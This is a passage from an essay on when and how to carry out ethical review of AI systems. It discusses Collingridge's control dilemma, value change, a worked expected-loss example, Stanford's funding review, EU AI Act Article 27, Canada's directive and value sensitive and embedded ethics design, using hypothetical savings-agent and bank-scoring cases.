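But reviewers rarely start with no relevant knowledge. Croy observes that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of the first cars. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that AI, unlike early space travel, mostly transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. Lenders, for instance, discriminated long before they had models. Someone reviewing the savings agent when it was only an idea could already know that advisers on commission have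 a reason to recommend the funds that pay it, and that people check a reliable machine less over time.

Some researchers want to predict, as early as possible, which futures a technology might lead to and which regulations people in those futures would accept, an approach described in *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025). In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) warns that such predictions still miss things and can favor thrilling scenarios over likely ones. In nanotechnology, for example, people worried about "grey goo", tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed all the matter on the planet, and paid less attention to more pressing problems. Early reviewers can therefore often name the kinds of harm to expect, but they can't say which will happen or how bad they will be.

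### What a software update can't undo

Collingridge's case studies included nuclear power stations, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle, which take years to build and are expensive to alter. Software is easier to change. The company behind Mara's agent could tonight require all two million customers to approve each trade again. The claim that late change is slow and expensive is therefore much weaker for AI systems than it was for cars.

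People's habits are harder to change. According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), late changes are expensive and also reduce user acceptance, because people have built practices around the technology. If Mara hasn't approved a trade in ten years, she will probably click "yes" on every one just to make the messages stop. The update lets her make the decision again, but it can't restore any skill she has lost. The evidence on how quickly people lose skills is mixed.

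Besides the technical ability to change a product, control requires administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. A regulator might want the approvals restored but have no legal power to require it. The company can restore them but may not want to, since customers who find approvals tedious can move to a rival. Competition was one of the obstacles to control that Collingridge identified, according to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

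Genus and Stirling also describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners assume that demand will grow and build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers then use the extra electricity, so the forecast seems to have been right. Something similar could happen with delegation. A company expects customers to want fewer decisions, so it removes the approvals. Customers get out of practice and come to want fewer decisions, and the company can then cite their behavior as proof that it was right.

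### Whether there is a good moment in between

Croy thinks the dilemma leaves out the most common situation, in which people can predict some of a technology's effects with some reliability. People gradually learn more about a technology and usually lose control over it bit by bit, so there may well be a time when they have a useful amount of both knowledge and control.

This is right about effects that appear quickly. If the company tried the agent on 500 customers for a year, it would learn that they misread the Thursday notices, and it could easily reword them before the launch. But the trial would reveal little about what ten years of delegation does to people, so a review timed well for the notices would come far too early to assess lost skills. For slow effects, there may be no moment when anyone knows enough about them and can still easily change the system.

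### When a technology changes the standards

Early and late reviewers may disagree on what counts as harm, although the argument so far has assumed they would agree. In *Ethics from Within*, a study of online discussions about Google's camera glasses, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) argue that early reviewers don't know how a technology will affect the values by which people will judge it. By the time its effects are clear, those values may already have changed.

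The usual example is the contraceptive pill. *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) describes sexual morality in the Netherlands before the pill, when sex was meant for married couples who wanted children and society policed women more strictly than men. Fear of pregnancy helped enforce these rules, and religious authorities warned that the pill would lead women to break them. *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts* (Swierstra, 2015) says that the pessimists were right about what would happen. But most people now call it emancipation rather than moral decay. A panel applying 1950s standards would have counted as the pill's main harm what a panel today would count as one of its main benefits.

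The pill changed how people applied some of the values they already held. Dutch family doctors had mostly discouraged earlier contraceptives, partly because these often failed, which could lead to abortions. The pill was reliable, so the same wish to prevent abortions now gave doctors a reason to prescribe it. Swierstra therefore compares morality to a force field, in which a technology can strengthen some values and weaken others.

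It is uncertain how much the pill itself contributed. Swierstra acknowledges that many Dutch people still live by the older rules, and that others had rejected them long before the pill. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, calls the pill's effect on sexual morality "alleged" and argues that no single force, technology included, drives every change in values. This uncertainty matters for crediting or blaming the pill, but less for the timing of review, because a late panel would judge by the new standards whatever caused the change.

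*Technology in Society*, a chapter of an engineering ethics textbook, uses mobile phones as an example of technology changing how people understand privacy. Most concert venues banned photos and videos before camera phones became widespread, and filming at concerts is now common. This is a weaker example than the pill, because venues may have wanted to protect the performers' recordings more than the audience's privacy. They may also have stopped enforcing the bans only because they couldn't search everyone's pockets, which wouldn't mean they cared less about what the bans protected.

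Conversely, people can follow a norm that few of them believe in. Van de Poel cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's example of female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso, where the practice is widespread although surveys show little personal support for it. Each person may go along because she thinks everyone else approves. Mara's friends might likewise regret no longer understanding their money, while each thinks the others find this normal. A reviewer who looked only at their behavior would conclude that they no longer minded.

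### Whether people have learned something or lost something

Suppose that by 2045 hardly anyone objects when an agent makes their financial decisions. Swierstra warns against two easy ways of judging this change. "Moral presentism" is the preference for today's standards, as if people in 2045 could not have learned anything. "Moral futurism" is the assumption that people in 2045 must know better because they come later. He also describes an "argument of habituation", in which promoters of a new technology say that people will get used to it. People often do, but they can also get used to bad things.

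Swierstra does not think that timeless principles can settle the matter. He recommends testing present and imagined future standards against each other, and treating a technology less like a defendant in court than like a teenager with whom parents keep renegotiating the rules. This is sensible procedural advice, but it gives a reviewer in 2045 no way to recognize a loss.

It would help to know whether people can still compare deciding for themselves with leaving decisions to an AI system. If many of them have managed their own savings, found that it added little to their lives, and can explain what worried their parents, they have probably learned something. If they have never done it and can't imagine doing it, they are more like Elster's fox, who decided he didn't want the grapes he couldn't reach. Women who took the pill could still live by the old rules if they preferred them, but someone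 who has never learned to judge a fund can't easily start deciding for herself.

It also matters who gains control. The pill gave women more control over their own lives, although Swierstra notes that it could also take away a wife's reason for refusing sex with her husband. When people stop making financial decisions, the company that runs their AI agent gains control, and it benefits if they don't mind.

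Losing a skill doesn't settle the question either. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make the skill of remembering unnecessary. He had a point, but few people would give up writing to get that skill back. People could also be right to stop caring who chooses between two bond funds. It would be more worrying if they no longer minded an agent deciding whether Mara should spend her deposit on a year at home with her sick father, because that decision is about what kind of life to lead.

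### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that a savings agent has one serious flaw, which will do harm worth 100 if nobody fixes it. A review at the idea stage has a 0.2 chance of finding the flaw, and fixing it then costs 2. Before release, the chance is 0.5 and the fix costs 10. Once people are using the agent, the chance is 0.95, but the fix costs 60, mostly because customers have to relearn what they have forgotten. For a single review,

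expected loss = chance of finding the flaw × cost of the fix + chance of missing it × 100.

| Review | Chance of finding the flaw | Cost of the fix | Expected loss | Expected loss if standards change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea stage only | 0.2 | 2 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Before release only | 0.5 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| In use only | 0.95, or 0.3 if standards change | 60 | 62 | 88 |
| All three | | | 29.2 | 39.6 |

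With all three reviews, a later review matters only if the earlier ones missed the flaw. The expected loss is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 62) = 29.2, which is little more than half the loss from the best single review.

The last column shows what happens if ten years of use have changed the standards, so that reviewers have only a 0.3 chance of recognizing the flaw. A late review alone is then the worst option in the table. Adding a late review to the two earlier ones still helps, but it lowers the expected loss from 44.4 to only 39.6, rather than to 29.2 as it would if the standards had not changed.

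With the other figures unchanged, if fixing the flaw in use meant a loss of only 5, a late review alone would have an expected loss of 9.75, nearly as low as the 8.3 for all three reviews. It would then make sense to release the agent and see what happened. But if standards had also changed, the expected loss from a late review alone would be 71.5, because nobody would see anything to fix.

These results assume that reviews cost nothing and never raise false alarms. If the two extra reviews together cost more than 25.8, a single review before release would be better. The results also assume that reviews are independent, so a flaw that one review misses is no harder for the next to find. In reality, some flaws are probably hard for any reviewer to find. If each later review finds whatever an earlier one would have found, plus some more, the expected loss with all three is 35.4. If standards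 also change, and the late review finds only the easiest 30% of flaws, it adds nothing because the earlier reviews will already have found them all. The expected loss is then 53.4, barely better than with a single review before release.

The most important assumption is that harm is counted by the original standards. By those standards, women's sexual freedom would have been the pill's "flaw", and a panel that removed it in 1955 would have been counted as successful. The calculation shows how much harm changed standards do if the old ones were right, but not whether they were right.

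### Keeping decisions reversible

Collingridge thought mistakes were inevitable, so his response to the dilemma was to favor decisions that people can easily correct rather than to seek better forecasts. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it. This favors small steps, low fixed costs and several options over a single large system. Mara could follow this advice by giving the agent only part of her savings at first and managing the rest herself. Her bank could have some officers keep assessing applications without seeing a score, so that it could still lend if it withdrew the model.

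Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive. The bank pays for officers whose work a model could do, and Mara gives up some evenings. Croy objects that nobody can tell whether flexibility is worth it without the predictions that Collingridge says are impossible. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have known that it was worth monitoring. Keeping as many options open as possible doesn't help either, because every decision closes some options and opens others. People need to predict which options will be useful and keep those open. When a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be more reasonable.

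This objection shows that reversibility can't replace foresight, but reversibility requires much less foresight than a full forecast. The bank only has to expect that its model may have a flaw and that experienced loan officers would be hard to replace. It doesn't have to know what the flaw will be. Croy's proposal is similarly modest, because he asks only that some of the alternatives under development be easy to correct.

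He applied this to teaching software in 1996, and preferred programs that help teachers decide over programs that decide for them, because teachers can adapt to cases that nobody planned for. He added that this would hold unless computers came to rival people's capacity for judgment and learning, which is much harder to rule out now than it was then. His case also depends on teachers still using their own judgment, because a program that only recommends is no easier to correct than one that decides if its users have stopped thinking about its recommendations.

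Genus and Stirling think that researchers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, and they want to revive his emphasis on openness and reversibility. But they think his approach of proceeding in small steps is poorly suited to problems that need rapid, large-scale change, such as climate change, although many small steps can add up to a big one. They also find the word "control" misleading because it makes society sound like the operator of a machine.

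Their most serious criticism is that Collingridge doesn't say who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over it. He wrote that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto, but he didn't explain how a group without power would get a veto. This gap matters for the bank's model because a decision that one person can reverse may be final for another. The bank can withdraw its model in an afternoon and lose very little. An applicant whom the model wrongly refused three years ago may have been paying rent ever since, and she had no say in whether the bank should try it.

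## Review as a condition for starting or using a system

If someone had found the fault in the bank's model before the bank installed it, the applicant who has been paying rent for three years might now own a flat. Correcting the model today helps future applicants but not her. This is the simplest argument for requiring ethical review before anything proceeds.

Reviewers also have more influence before a project starts or a system is in use. A researcher who wants a grant will answer awkward questions to get it, and so will a bank that needs permission to use a model. Once the model is saving the bank money, the bank has a reason to resist the changes a reviewer wants.

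But a compulsory review delays good systems along with bad ones. If the model is fairer than the loan officers it would replace, applicants face the officers' prejudices for as long as the review lasts, and those who are turned down won't know that the review played a part. Reviewers also have to judge a system before anyone has used it, and because of the control dilemma they will probably judge it badly.

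### Lazar's case for anticipatory ethics

Anticipatory ethics means looking for a technology's ethical problems before they occur, in order to change the technology. The philosopher Seth Lazar defends it in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He thinks people need it most where four conditions hold:

1. The technology is advancing rapidly.
2. Little time may pass between a research discovery and its use throughout society.
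3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have ways to influence the outcome in advance.

Lazar thinks AI meets all four, though he concedes that it is contentious whether the gap between discovery and use is short. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have pointed out that research often takes a long time to turn into products, which would leave more time to wait and see. Lazar replies that companies can now deliver a new model to billions of people as a software update. Google's founders needed about five years to bring their doctoral research on ranking web pages to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, a new method for predicting clicks could go from a research conference to 700 million Facebook users within months.

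These examples show how fast companies can change products that people already use, but not how fast banks or hospitals change the way they work. An update could give Mara's savings agent new powers overnight, whereas her bank might spend two years deciding whether to buy a new scoring model. There is therefore a stronger case for looking ahead with the agent.

Lazar limits anticipatory ethics to the "technological horizon", the possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. Reviewers should consider plausible extensions of today's systems in roughly today's institutions. They should identify features of a system that make particular harms or benefits more likely, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. For example, large platform companies already have considerable power over their users, and AI agents that act for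 those users would probably concentrate power further. Designers and regulators can work on that hazard even if it never materializes.

Lazar thinks the method is usually a bad strategy past the horizon, because almost anything becomes possible there and nobody can redesign a system that is only imagined. He suspects that even AI capable of transforming every sector of society lies within the horizon, because it will probably resemble today's models and come from the same companies. He accepts that experts disagree about this.

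The limit is sensible, but it suits fast effects better than slow ones. Lazar's method holds a system's surroundings roughly fixed, which is reasonable for the first two years of using a savings agent. Over ten years, the agent may change Mara's skills and her idea of what a sensible adult does, and both are part of those surroundings. Lazar warns that people who rely on very capable AI to solve their problems risk becoming unable to solve them. So he would list lost skills as a hazard, but his method can't show how much skill people would lose.

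Lazar's main evidence that foresight works is the case of discrimination by machine-learning models. He argues that it has done less harm than the research might have led people to fear, because researchers exposed the risk early, proposed remedies and opposed the worst systems. This may be true, but the fears may instead have been exaggerated, and Lazar offers no way to tell the two explanations apart. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which he lists among his references, measured errors in commercial products that were already on sale, so some of the research wasn't foresight.

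### Older methods of foresight

Governments and companies were trying to forecast the effects of new technologies long before modern AI. *Ethical Foresight Analysis* (Floridi and Strait, 2020) reviews six methods for forecasting ethical issues. One is the Delphi method, which the 2026 survey of AI risks used. Another is the prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Google and Microsoft have used these internally to predict launch dates, but Floridi and Strait found no recorded case of anyone using them to forecast a technology's ethical outcomes. Technology assessment is broader. In some versions, experts advise decision-makers, while in others, citizens help develop the product from the beginning.

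All of these depend on people outside the company knowing what the product does. Companies often don't want to show outsiders an unfinished product, and consulting many groups can greatly delay a launch. Economists' models of complex systems don't help much, because ethical considerations are nearly impossible to turn into variables.

Floridi and Strait also report that forecasters predict small moral changes better than large ones. They distinguish local questions, which people renegotiate all the time, from institutional norms, such as what counts as informed consent, and from abstract principles, which change very slowly. A panel could probably predict whether customers will object to an agent that trades on a Sunday, but it would have much more trouble predicting whether people in 2045 will still think that adults should understand their own finances. Effects on autonomy raise many of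 these larger questions. Floridi and Strait therefore treat foresight as only one tool in an ethical review.

### Whether speculation does harm

Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007), an essay about nanotechnology, objects that speculation displaces present problems. A speculative argument starts with an "if" about what a technology might one day do and moves to a "then" that seems to need attention now, and the audience forgets how unlikely the "if" was. For example, a panel reviewing a savings agent might discuss how households could become helpless if such agents one day managed all their affairs, and overlook the commission this agent already takes on the funds it recommends.

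Lazar rejects the premise that attention to future risks must reduce attention to present ones. He regards that as an empirical question, and adds that future harms may be more serious. He may be right about public debate, where alarm about future systems can also draw attention to current ones. But a review panel has a fixed number of hours, and if it uses them all to discuss what might happen in 2045, it won't check the commission. Nordmann's objection is therefore stronger against a panel than against a field of research.

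Critics also accuse anticipatory ethics of spreading hype, since anyone who warns about powerful AI has to agree with its sellers that it is or soon will be powerful. Lazar answers that a conditional claim can't plausibly do this, because describing what would follow from a capability doesn't promise that it will arrive. But a conditional can still feed hype, since a salesperson would quote only the first half of "If the agent beats human advisers, customers will stop learning about money." The better safeguard is to check the condition against evidence from somebody who isn't selling the product.

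The hardest objection to answer is van de Poel's point that surprises remain however carefully people forecast. People put technologies to uses that nobody planned. Floridi and Strait mention that people first expected the telephone to serve mainly for broadcasting music. Lazar can accept this because he promises a list of hazards, not a complete forecast. But a successful review then shows only that the reviewers found nothing too serious among the problems they thought of, which is why van de Poel wants society to treat a system's introduction as an experiment.

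### Stanford's condition for research money

At Stanford University, participating grant programs withhold funding until researchers complete an Ethics and Society Review. The review began with an email from the philosopher Debra Satz about a rejected grant proposal. She remarked that existing ethics boards consider risks to the people in a study but not risks to society. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein, who was on the same proposal, developed her remark into the review, which he calls "a gate to funding" in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

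Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing what risks their project could create for society, who could suffer and what they will do about it. A panel from fields such as anthropology, medicine, computer science and philosophy then judges whether those measures are adequate and adds risks the applicants missed. If the panel isn't satisfied, it discusses the project with the applicants, who revise their plans. If the panel still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, it tells the funder.

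The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. One team developing wearable robots had thought carefully about the safety of its volunteers but had not considered the privacy problems that might arise once people wore the robots outside the laboratory.

Everyone who answered a survey about the review said they would be willing to go through it again, and over half thought it had improved the design of their project. Bernstein had expected researchers to complain about red tape. The results are encouraging but weak evidence, because the respondents' own university ran the review and their funding had depended on it. The design changes could have been large or trivial, and the survey doesn't show whether any of the projects did less harm as a result.

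Making funding conditional on review seems to address a known problem. According to *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), AI researchers often skip the impact statements they are supposed to submit, or write very little and treat the task as a formality. Those who do write one tend to stress benefits, perhaps because they expect reviewers to hold any admitted harm against them. At Stanford, applicants can't skip the statement, and the panel will raise the omission with anyone who mentions only benefits.

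The pressure can also lead people to comply without thinking. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, complain that ethics approval for research has become a "tick box" exercise for some, a hurdle to get over before the real work starts. Stanford's back-and-forth between panel and applicant makes thoughtless compliance harder than a form would, but a clever applicant can still learn what panels like to read.

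### What five years of reviews found

The people who run the review reported on it in a letter to the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's research (Stanford HAI, 2024; HAI is Stanford's institute for human-centered AI). They count more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, with $67 million in funding. They also urge the foundation to adopt a similar review, so the letter isn't a neutral evaluation. But they coded every proposal and the panelists' comments by the risks raised, which gives an unusual record of what early reviewers notice.

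| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening existing inequities | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors and malfunctions | 34% |
| Leaving affected communities out of the design | 26% |
| Users misapplying or misreading the tool | 23% |

Lost skill and lost autonomy are not among these common risks. Their absence doesn't mean reviewers thought them unimportant, since many of the projects were years away from daily use and bias has a large literature that shows reviewers what to look for. The closest the letter comes is an example of an AI tool that helps doctors make decisions. Researchers might promise that the tool will "augment" doctors rather than replace them, and the panel might ask how the design ensures this. The example raises the concern that overreliance could harm patients but doesn't address what happens to the doctors' own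 judgment.

The organizers found that panels made more progress when they considered where people would use a technology, not just the technology itself. For example, a tool for diagnosing certain cancers raises different concerns if an insurance company might use it to deny claims. The organizers also found that researchers without training in ethics need specific questions, such as whose interests the project leaves out.

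Those prompts helped one team realize that its algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic could also help someone develop poisons. The team promised to publicize the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panel asked for more. The team then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and came back for help. In response, the organizers wrote guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Without the review, the team might have found the problem only after releasing the tool.

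The letter doesn't give the number of projects the panel advised against, so it is hard to know whether the review ever stops a project. David Magnus, one of the founders, told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that the biggest challenge was getting from 35 or 40 proposals to 400 or 4,000. But more than 160 proposals over five years is a little over 30 a year, so the review had not grown by 2024.

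Larger programs review proposals in stages. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* describes how Horizon 2020, the EU's former research program, conducted an ethics review of every proposal in line for funding. Applicants filled in a checklist, independent experts screened many of the proposals, and only the serious or complex cases got a full assessment. This process works for problems already on the checklist, but it would probably have missed the wearable robots, whose designers didn't know they had a problem to declare.

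None of these arrangements affects a company that pays for its own research. If the savings agent's maker doesn't apply for a grant, no panel will review its research.

### The assessment in Article 27

The EU's AI Act makes review a condition of using a system rather than of funding it. Article 27 requires certain organizations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for nearly all the high-risk uses the Act lists. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance, as the law firm Freshfields confirms, so it covers Mara's bank.

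The bank would have to describe how the model fits into its lending, how long and how often it will use the model, and which groups of people the model is likely to affect. It would also have to set out the specific harms those people could suffer, how staff will oversee the model, and what the bank will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. In similar cases, the bank may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the company that made the model.

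The bank then sends its results to the national authority that supervises AI products, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer before going ahead. Article 27 doesn't require anyone outside the bank to approve the assessment, nor does it require the bank to consult borrowers. The bank therefore judges its own assessment, whereas at Stanford an independent panel can delay funding. The authority could still investigate if an assessment is alarming, and a bank that has recorded a risk in writing will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about it.

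The bank has to update the assessment if it considers that any part has changed or is out of date, but there is no fixed date for reviewing it. Suppose that after three years the loan officers can no longer assess an application without the score. The bank's description of human oversight would then be wrong, and the duty to update would apply. But the bank has to notice the change first, which is hard once its officers have lost the skill.

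Mara's savings agent falls outside Article 27 altogether, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring borrowers but not managing their investments.

### How the 2026 amendment moved the dates

The bank doesn't have to carry out the assessment yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the Act's rules on human oversight, also delayed this duty from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the high-risk rules now start on August 2, 2028. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause in regulation.

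The amendment also makes the assessment easier to write. In the original text, which appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the assessment was meant to complement the one that data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data. The bank may now refer to that earlier assessment or copy the relevant parts into the new one. This avoids duplicate work, but an assessment about personal data is unlikely to cover how the model affects the officers' skills.

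For Mara, an exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. If a system was on the market or in use before the new date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Her bank already has its model and may never have to assess it if the design stays the same. According to the regulation's preamble, later copies of the same model share the exemption, so another bank could apparently start using it in 2029 without an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

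This exemption gives companies an incentive to launch before the deadline and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would make a model fairer. It also extends beyond Article 27, so Mara could lose the explanation that Article 86 would otherwise entitle her to.

### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's federal government has had a comparable duty since 2020. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system to make decisions about people or help officials make them. The assessment is a questionnaire, and the score places the system on one of four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. Higher levels bring more duties, such as review by outside experts and a final decision by a person.

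| | Stanford's review | Article 27 | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must go through it | Applicants to participating grant programs | Public bodies, providers of public services, and users of credit and some insurance models | Federal departments |
| What it must precede | Release of the money | First use | First use |
| Who judges the risks | A panel from several fields | The organization itself | The department, with outside experts at higher levels |
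| Who can stop the project | The funder, on the panel's advice | Nobody has to approve it | Ministers must approve systems at the highest level |

Canadian departments must also publish their results and review them on a schedule, while under Article 27 the bank decides when its assessment is out of date. The scale fits Collingridge's concern with reversibility, because the amount of scrutiny depends on how hard the harm would be to undo. But the directive doesn't cover private banks, and a department that scores its own questionnaire has an interest in a low score.

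### What a review before use can catch

A review before first use is well suited to finding unfair scoring. Researchers have studied the problem for years, Article 27 requires the bank to identify which groups the model may harm, and the bank can run the model on past applications before new applicants depend on it. This test is limited because the bank knows which past borrowers repaid, but can't know whether the people it refused would have. If its officers used to turn away most applicants from one district, the records contain few borrowers from there, and a model that wrongly refuses the same people may look accurate.

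Mara's gradual loss of financial judgment is much harder to catch. A reviewer of the savings agent could identify the hazard but not how serious it would be. Because the evidence on lost skills is mixed, the reviewer would find it hard to justify refusing people a product that saves them money.

The reviewer can approve the agent with conditions. She could require it to keep asking customers before large sales, forbid its maker from taking commission, or make the approval expire after two years. These conditions would be worth having even if the feared loss turned out to be small.

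She could also have the company test a sample of customers before they switch the agent on. The test would record how well they can judge a fund or a mortgage offer, and what they think an adult should understand about money. Testing costs little at the start, and without it a later reviewer would have no earlier results to compare the customers with.

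## Ethicists working inside the design process

By the time a reviewer approves the savings agent for launch, its designers have made hundreds of small decisions without her, such as what the Thursday notice says, how many funds fit on the screen and whether the agent explains a sale before or after making it. These decisions may affect Mara's autonomy more than any condition the reviewer attaches at the end. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore want ethicists and designers to carry out ethical review together throughout the design process.

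### Value sensitive design

The best-known method for bringing ethics into the design process is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the 1980s. Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide it into three kinds of investigation in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study the people affected, for example by comparing what users say with what they do. In a technical investigation, they examine which values a technology's features support or hinder, and build new features where needed. Designers go back and forth between these investigations as they develop the product.

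An early project applied the idea of informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The researchers took informed consent to require that people receive accurate information, understand it, are competent to decide, act voluntarily and have a real chance to say no. They then checked how well two web browsers had met these criteria since 1995. By 1999 the browsers gave users more information about cookies, but not about what harm or benefit to expect from them, and still accepted every cookie by default.

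The researchers next redesigned a browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red. Their tests led them to add a criterion, minimal distraction, that their analysis of consent had missed. People who face too many requests stop reading them and accept or refuse automatically. The same would happen to Mara if her agent asked her to approve 200 trades a year.

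Friedman's method also requires designers to consider indirect stakeholders, people who are affected by a system but never use it. Friedman and colleagues give the example of medical records systems, whose designers often thought about insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but too little about patients' privacy. For the bank's scoring model, the loan officer is a direct stakeholder and Mara is an indirect one, so a design team that interviewed only the model's users would not hear from applicants like her.

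### How a value becomes a design requirement

"Respect autonomy" is too vague an instruction for a programmer. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes a hierarchy with values at the top, norms for a particular setting below them, and design requirements at the bottom. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide for designers, uses autonomy as its example. One norm is not to steer users' decisions, and the requirements include always showing the available options and the pros and cons of each.

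A team can meet a requirement and still violate the norm behind it, because these steps aren't deductions. An agent that listed all 400 available funds would show Mara every option, but the order of the list would still influence her choice.

The result also depends on how designers define the value. Van de Poel shows this with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, users need a screen where they can decide who sees what. Likewise, the accounts of autonomy lead to different designs for a savings agent.

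| What the designers mean by autonomy | Norm | Requirement for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding for oneself | Leave the choices to Mara | Ask her before every trade |
| Delegating on terms she understands and can end | Take over only what she has knowingly handed over | Show what her instructions leave open, and let her pause the agent at no cost |
| Having values of her own | Don't shape her wishes for the maker's benefit | Take no commission on funds |

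Friedman and colleagues define autonomy as people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them reach their goals. This definition covers agency but leaves out authenticity. A customer whom the agent had taught to want expensive funds could still plan and act towards that goal, so a team that relied on this definition might never write the requirement in the last row.

Values can also conflict. In Van de Poel's example, a lighter car uses less fuel but has less room for safety features. Designers can set a minimum for each value, look for another acceptable way to specify one of them, or invent something that avoids the conflict. The agent's designers might have it ask Mara only about trades above a sum she chooses, instead of sending her 200 requests or none.

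There is little evidence that this approach works. Van de Poel, who is sympathetic to it, finds few good cases in which designers addressed several values from start to finish and someone systematically evaluated the result. He adds that there are no good methods yet for checking whether a design embodies the values its makers intended. A company could therefore sincerely advertise its agent as designed to support human autonomy but be unable to show that the design does so.

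### Embedded ethics in medical AI

Designers can use Friedman's method without an ethicist, but in embedded ethics, an ethicist or social scientist joins the development team. The researchers who proposed this for medical AI in 2022 wanted that person involved from the planning stage and meeting regularly with the team, because developers who call an ethicist only when they notice a problem can miss others. They thought the lead developer might keep the final say, much as doctors do when they consult a hospital ethicist, and wanted each team to agree in advance on how to handle disagreements.

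*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2025) describes nine methods that embedded ethics researchers used in seven health projects, beginning with a pilot at the Technical University of Munich in 2019. The researchers reviewed the literature and mapped who had a stake in each project. They observed and interviewed their technical colleagues, held focus groups, and interviewed patients' representatives and other outsiders. They also checked data for bias, ran workshops, and published jointly with engineers and doctors. In one workshop, robotics engineers and nurses worked together to build a model care robot out of Lego, then discussed the values it expressed.

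In a project on brain implants, the embedded researchers studied how neuroscientists dealt with their patients and concluded that trials needed plans for what happens to an implant when the trial ends. In another, on software that flags anomalies in chest X-rays, the gap in accuracy between men and women was wider among older patients, so the software served old women particularly badly. The team working on an algorithm meant to help hospitals with moral dilemmas included patients' likely quality of life after treatment as well as how long they would live. Nursing students in a focus group suggested ways of using care robots that the engineers hadn't thought of.

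The exit plans are the best argument for embedding ethicists in projects, because someone who read only a funding proposal could easily have overlooked the need for such plans. The X-ray result is a weaker argument, since an outside auditor with the same data could have found it. Willem and colleagues were also describing their own projects. They recommend at least one full-time position for a project's whole duration, which many projects can't afford.

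No study seems to have compared AI systems built with an embedded ethicist to similar systems built without one. *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) mentions a common complaint of "a certain silence" about the effects of such work. Some evidence comes from older laboratory studies, cited in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), in which embedded researchers documented changes in what scientists considered and did. So embedding can probably change decisions, though not always for the better. According to *embedded ethics and the soft impacts of technology* (2024), confirming the benefits will take substantial long-term studies, but the prospect of more ethically sensitive developers can already justify wider adoption. That seems fair for a well-funded hospital project, but it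 wouldn't justify requiring a full-time ethicist everywhere.

### From assessing a technology to accompanying it

Verbeek wants ethicists to "accompany" a technology through its design and use, and to ask how people can live well with it. He thinks they have wrongly acted as border guards who protect humans from technology by declaring each new device acceptable or not. If technologies help shape how people perceive, act and judge, there is no such border between humans and technology.

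Verbeek's example is a system for patients with a severe lung disease, who need exercise but can easily overdo it. Sensors track their activity and condition, and a website advises them how much to do. An ethicist who checked only whether the system was safe, reliable and not too invasive would miss other effects. Constant monitoring might lead patients to see their whole lives in medical terms, and they would bear more of the responsibility when something went wrong. Verbeek suggests that designers could limit patients to checking their condition twice a day and require regular visits to a nurse or doctor.

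The visits seem sensible, but the limit on checks is debatable. It takes away a choice to protect patients' understanding of themselves, and a patient who feels breathless in the evening may have a good reason to check a third time. Designers can hardly decide whether the limit is justified without asking patients.

Verbeek has designers ask three questions to find such effects in advance. The first is where an influence acts. It can be physical, like a turnstile, or cognitive, like a navigation system that beeps when the driver speeds. It can also be contextual, like a good train service, which affects whether people drive to work.

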